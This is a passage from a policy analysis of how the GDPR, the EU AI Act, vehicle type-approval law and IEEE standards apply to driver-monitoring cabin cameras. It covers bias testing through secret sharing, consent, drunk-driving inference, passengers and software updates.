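A supplier must know the skin tone of its test drivers to compare error rates by skin tone, yet the GDPR requires it to collect as little sensitive data as possible. Article 4a of the AI Act resolves part of this conflict. The EU's 2026 amendments describe detecting bias as a substantial public interest, which connects the article to one of the GDPR's exceptions for special-category data. According to Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* (2026), the EU's data-protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the strict-necessity test. The final text applies that test to everyone who relies on the article.

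The permission is weaker once a camera is on sale. For suppliers of high-risk systems, Article 4a refers to the AI Act's rules on training, validation and testing data, so it may not cover checks of how the camera treats drivers on the road. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of hiring software, concluded that, under the earlier rules, such monitoring could rely only on the GDPR. The new article lets deployers look for bias, but the ban on sharing prevents a haulier that finds a problem from passing the sensitive data to the supplier.

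The study's approach is multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's data. A simplified version for fleet cameras might work as follows. Each driver's phone takes the driver's number of false alarms and splits it into two random parts that add up to the true number. It sends one part to the supplier and the other to a trade union. For three drivers from the same group, the figures might be:

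| Driver | False alarms | Part sent to the supplier | Part sent to the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 57 | −55 |
| B | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 13 | −9 |
| Total | 6 | 50 | −44 |

The supplier and the union exchange only their totals, and 50 − 44 gives the 6 false alarms in the group. Neither can tell how many alarms driver C had. To hide which group a driver belongs to, each phone sends parts for every group, using zero as the true number for the groups the driver isn't in. The parties can count the drivers in each group the same way.

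The method fails if the supplier and the union pool their parts, and it needs much larger groups than this one, because a total for three people reveals too much. A regulator might also treat the parts as sensitive data, which Article 4a forbids other parties from receiving. The supplier could reply that it cannot learn anything about anyone from a random number, and the Court of Justice's relative approach to personal data gives that argument some support. A supplier should ask its data-protection authority before relying on this argument.

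The system can reduce the bias more simply, and without sensitive data, by measuring how far the driver's eyes are open at the start of the journey and comparing later readings with that baseline. The rules for the distraction warning already allow a minute for calibration. In the example above, subtracting each driver's baseline would remove most of the difference between the groups if that difference came from eye shape. The method works poorly for a driver who is already tired when setting off, and the supplier would still need volunteers to prove that it works.

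### A compulsory camera against individual control

IEEE's principle of data agency calls for people to control their data, while EU law requires a driver monitor in every new car. The GDPR does not remove this tension, because the compulsory warning does not depend on the driver's consent. Drivers can silence the warning only until they next start the car. The main justification for the requirement is that it also protects people outside the car.

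The best available compromise is to separate the warning from every other use of the camera. The warning is then mandatory, but the driver decides separately about clips, mood detection and personal profiles, and can refuse any of them without losing anything else. A menu setting gives little protection if the software can still transmit the data. The AUTOPSY project therefore developed a "privacy manager", a component meant to give more control over the data that leave a vehicle.

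Critics, including the American magazine Reason, find it unclear how anyone will enforce the closed-loop rule. Compliance could be easier to verify if every transmission of cabin data had to pass through one component that had no connection to the compulsory warning. An inspector could then examine that component instead of all the software in the car. The carmaker would have to show that no other route existed, which is a narrower task than showing that the whole vehicle respects privacy.

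### Cognitive load and alcohol

The frameworks cover some inferences about drivers only loosely. Carmakers may add warnings for cognitive distraction to the compulsory system, but the approval test does not cover them, so a car could warn drivers that their minds are wandering without anyone having checked whether the warnings are accurate. The AI Act's notice duty for emotion recognition does not cover these warnings either, because mental workload is not an emotion in the ordinary sense. IEEE 7014 covers cognitive states but is voluntary.

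Better detection may also require more intimate data. In June 2026, according to Reason, the US road safety agency NHTSA sought comments on a study of a prototype that would combine gaze with heart-rate variability, the car's lane position and the time to a possible collision. In Europe, heart-rate data would raise the question of whether it counts as health data, which gaze angles mostly do not. Until the rules are clearer, carmakers should treat additional warnings as part of the closed loop and publish their false-alarm rates.

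EU law requires an interface for a breath-alcohol interlock, but it does not require software that infers drunkenness from a driver's face or behaviour. A 2021 US law goes further by requiring new cars to detect impaired drivers passively and to prevent or limit their driving, but NHTSA missed its 2024 deadline for the detailed rules and now aims for 2027.

Research systems are far from what such a law would need. *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (2026), which compares driver coaching in Britain and Nigeria, describes software that uses data from a whole trip to predict whether it resembles trips after which drivers reported drinking. The study stresses that this prediction is neither a breathalyser result nor a legal finding of impairment. It also calls for a real opt-out and protection against reusing the data to punish drivers.

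Because drunk driving is rare, false accusations are likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 journey in 200 involves a drunk driver, and that a system flags 90% of these journeys and 2% of the others. In 10,000 journeys it would flag 45 drunk drivers and 199 sober ones, so more than four in five flagged drivers would be sober. That is tolerable if the system only sounds a chime, but not if it prevents the car from moving. Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, gives the example of a car that stops at the roadside, where police may come to investigate.

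European law would regulate such a system mainly through general rules. Intoxication, like fatigue, is a physical state, so detecting it probably doesn't count as emotion recognition. A stored suspicion of drunk driving comes close to data on offences, which the GDPR protects separately. If a controller is responsible for the system, the car's refusal to drive might also count as an automated decision with significant effects, unlike a warning that the driver can ignore. A dedicated rule would be better than these general ones, and it should require a breath test or similar measurement before the car restricts the driver.

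### Passengers and later updates

Passengers have the least protection. The distraction warning must not identify any occupant, but that rule doesn't cover other functions that film the whole cabin. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) expects monitoring to extend to passengers' posture, conversations and the presence of children, and recommends processing on the device. Detecting children is a good reason to monitor the back seat, since a child left in a hot car may die, but a system can do this without recording who is there.

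Driverless cars may go further and estimate what their passengers want. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone* (2026) presents a prototype that does this and warns that a wrong inference could make the car drive inappropriately. All the participants were adults, so the results are little evidence of how well the approach would work for children. Because the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, a system that did this from faces or voices might be high-risk, although lawmakers were probably thinking of other uses. Even then, the Act would not oblige a private owner to tell a passenger about the system.

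Software updates can change the purpose of a camera long after type approval. UN Regulation No 156 requires carmakers to assess whether an update affects an approved system. An update that adds mood detection without changing the distraction warning may therefore need no new approval for the warning. Under the AI Act, however, mood detection is a new use with its own risk tier, and under the GDPR it needs its own legal basis and notice. The owner may see only a line in the release notes. Carmakers should treat each new type of detection as a new installation, leave it off until the driver chooses it, and reopen the impact assessment before release.

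### Are the frameworks too general?

*From Review to Design* (Khana, Shariff and colleagues, 2026) is the main published comparison of the three frameworks for driver monitoring. It concludes that the GDPR, the AI Act and IEEE's standards offer important guidance but "lack the specificity required" for in-cabin sensing. It proposes a modular design framework with configurable consent, fairness-aware development, tools for explaining the system's behaviour and safeguards for drivers' emotional well-being. It also includes a risk analysis and procedures for responding to incidents.

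The criticism describes the three texts fairly, since none of them specifies how long a driver may look away, how many false alarms are acceptable or what a cabin camera may film. However, EU vehicle law answers several such questions for the compulsory distraction warning. It defines the zones of the cabin, sets limits of 3.5 and 6 seconds on looking away, forbids identification and requires a closed loop. The European Commission's *ADDW Q&A* (2025) is a separate guide to applying these rules. The rules may also spread beyond Europe, as a proposed United Nations regulation on distraction warnings builds on the EU's text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

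The claim is therefore wrong about the time limits and basic data rules for the compulsory warning, but it holds elsewhere. Vehicle law does not require carmakers to compare error rates between groups, sets no limit on false alarms and includes no test of data flows. For systems that are not compulsory, most of the detailed guidance is non-binding, including CNIL's position on truck cabs. Few specific technical rules cover mood detection, mental workload or passengers. More detail alone would not solve the enforcement problem, because compliance with the closed-loop rule is hard to verify even though the rule is fairly specific.

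The design framework's value depends on how the camera is used. Configurable consent suits cabin clips and mood-sensing cabins, but it cannot govern a compulsory warning, and it gives truck drivers little protection because they may be afraid to refuse. The framework's incident procedures may be more useful, because vehicle law does not give carmakers the AI Act's duties to monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents. A carmaker could adopt the procedures now and count, for example, how often drivers report false alarms after each update. Like IEEE's guidance, though, the framework is voluntary, so carmakers face no penalty for ignoring it.

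### Other comparisons

Shahlaei and Berente take a more favourable view of EU law. In their guide for car industry managers, they argue that its data and AI rules often reinforce one another and that earlier laws foreshadow later ones. They are business researchers and do not offer legal advice. Their view fits the situation of a haulier that can reuse its impact assessment better than that of a carmaker whose distraction warning falls between two laws. It is also compatible with Khana and colleagues' criticism, since general rules can support one another without giving an engineer a threshold.

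The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. A driver cannot use it to obtain their gaze data and pass them to an insurer, however. The right covers only data that the company can lawfully obtain without disproportionate effort, and the closed-loop rule prevents the carmaker from obtaining gaze data. The driver may still be able to claim clips and driving scores stored on the carmaker's server.

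Modulos' vendor guide, *AI governance for automotive from type approval to the EU AI Act*, classes the compulsory warnings as high-risk safety components. It applies the AI Act's duty to notify people only to systems that infer emotions or categorise people by biometric data. An ordinary distraction warning does neither, so on this reading the driver is owed no such notice. *Drowsiness and fatigue recognition systems for connected vehicles* examines the AI Act's requirements for recognising fatigue. Those requirements can apply directly to the supplier of a fleet camera, but for factory-fitted systems they depend on vehicle law.

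In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS said that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, which may settle some of the open questions. No draft had appeared by the middle of the year, though IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that the final version could follow by the end of 2026. The guidelines should help most with fleet cameras, because both laws apply to them in full. But only a change to the vehicle rules can add a limit on false alarms to the approval test for the compulsory warnings.
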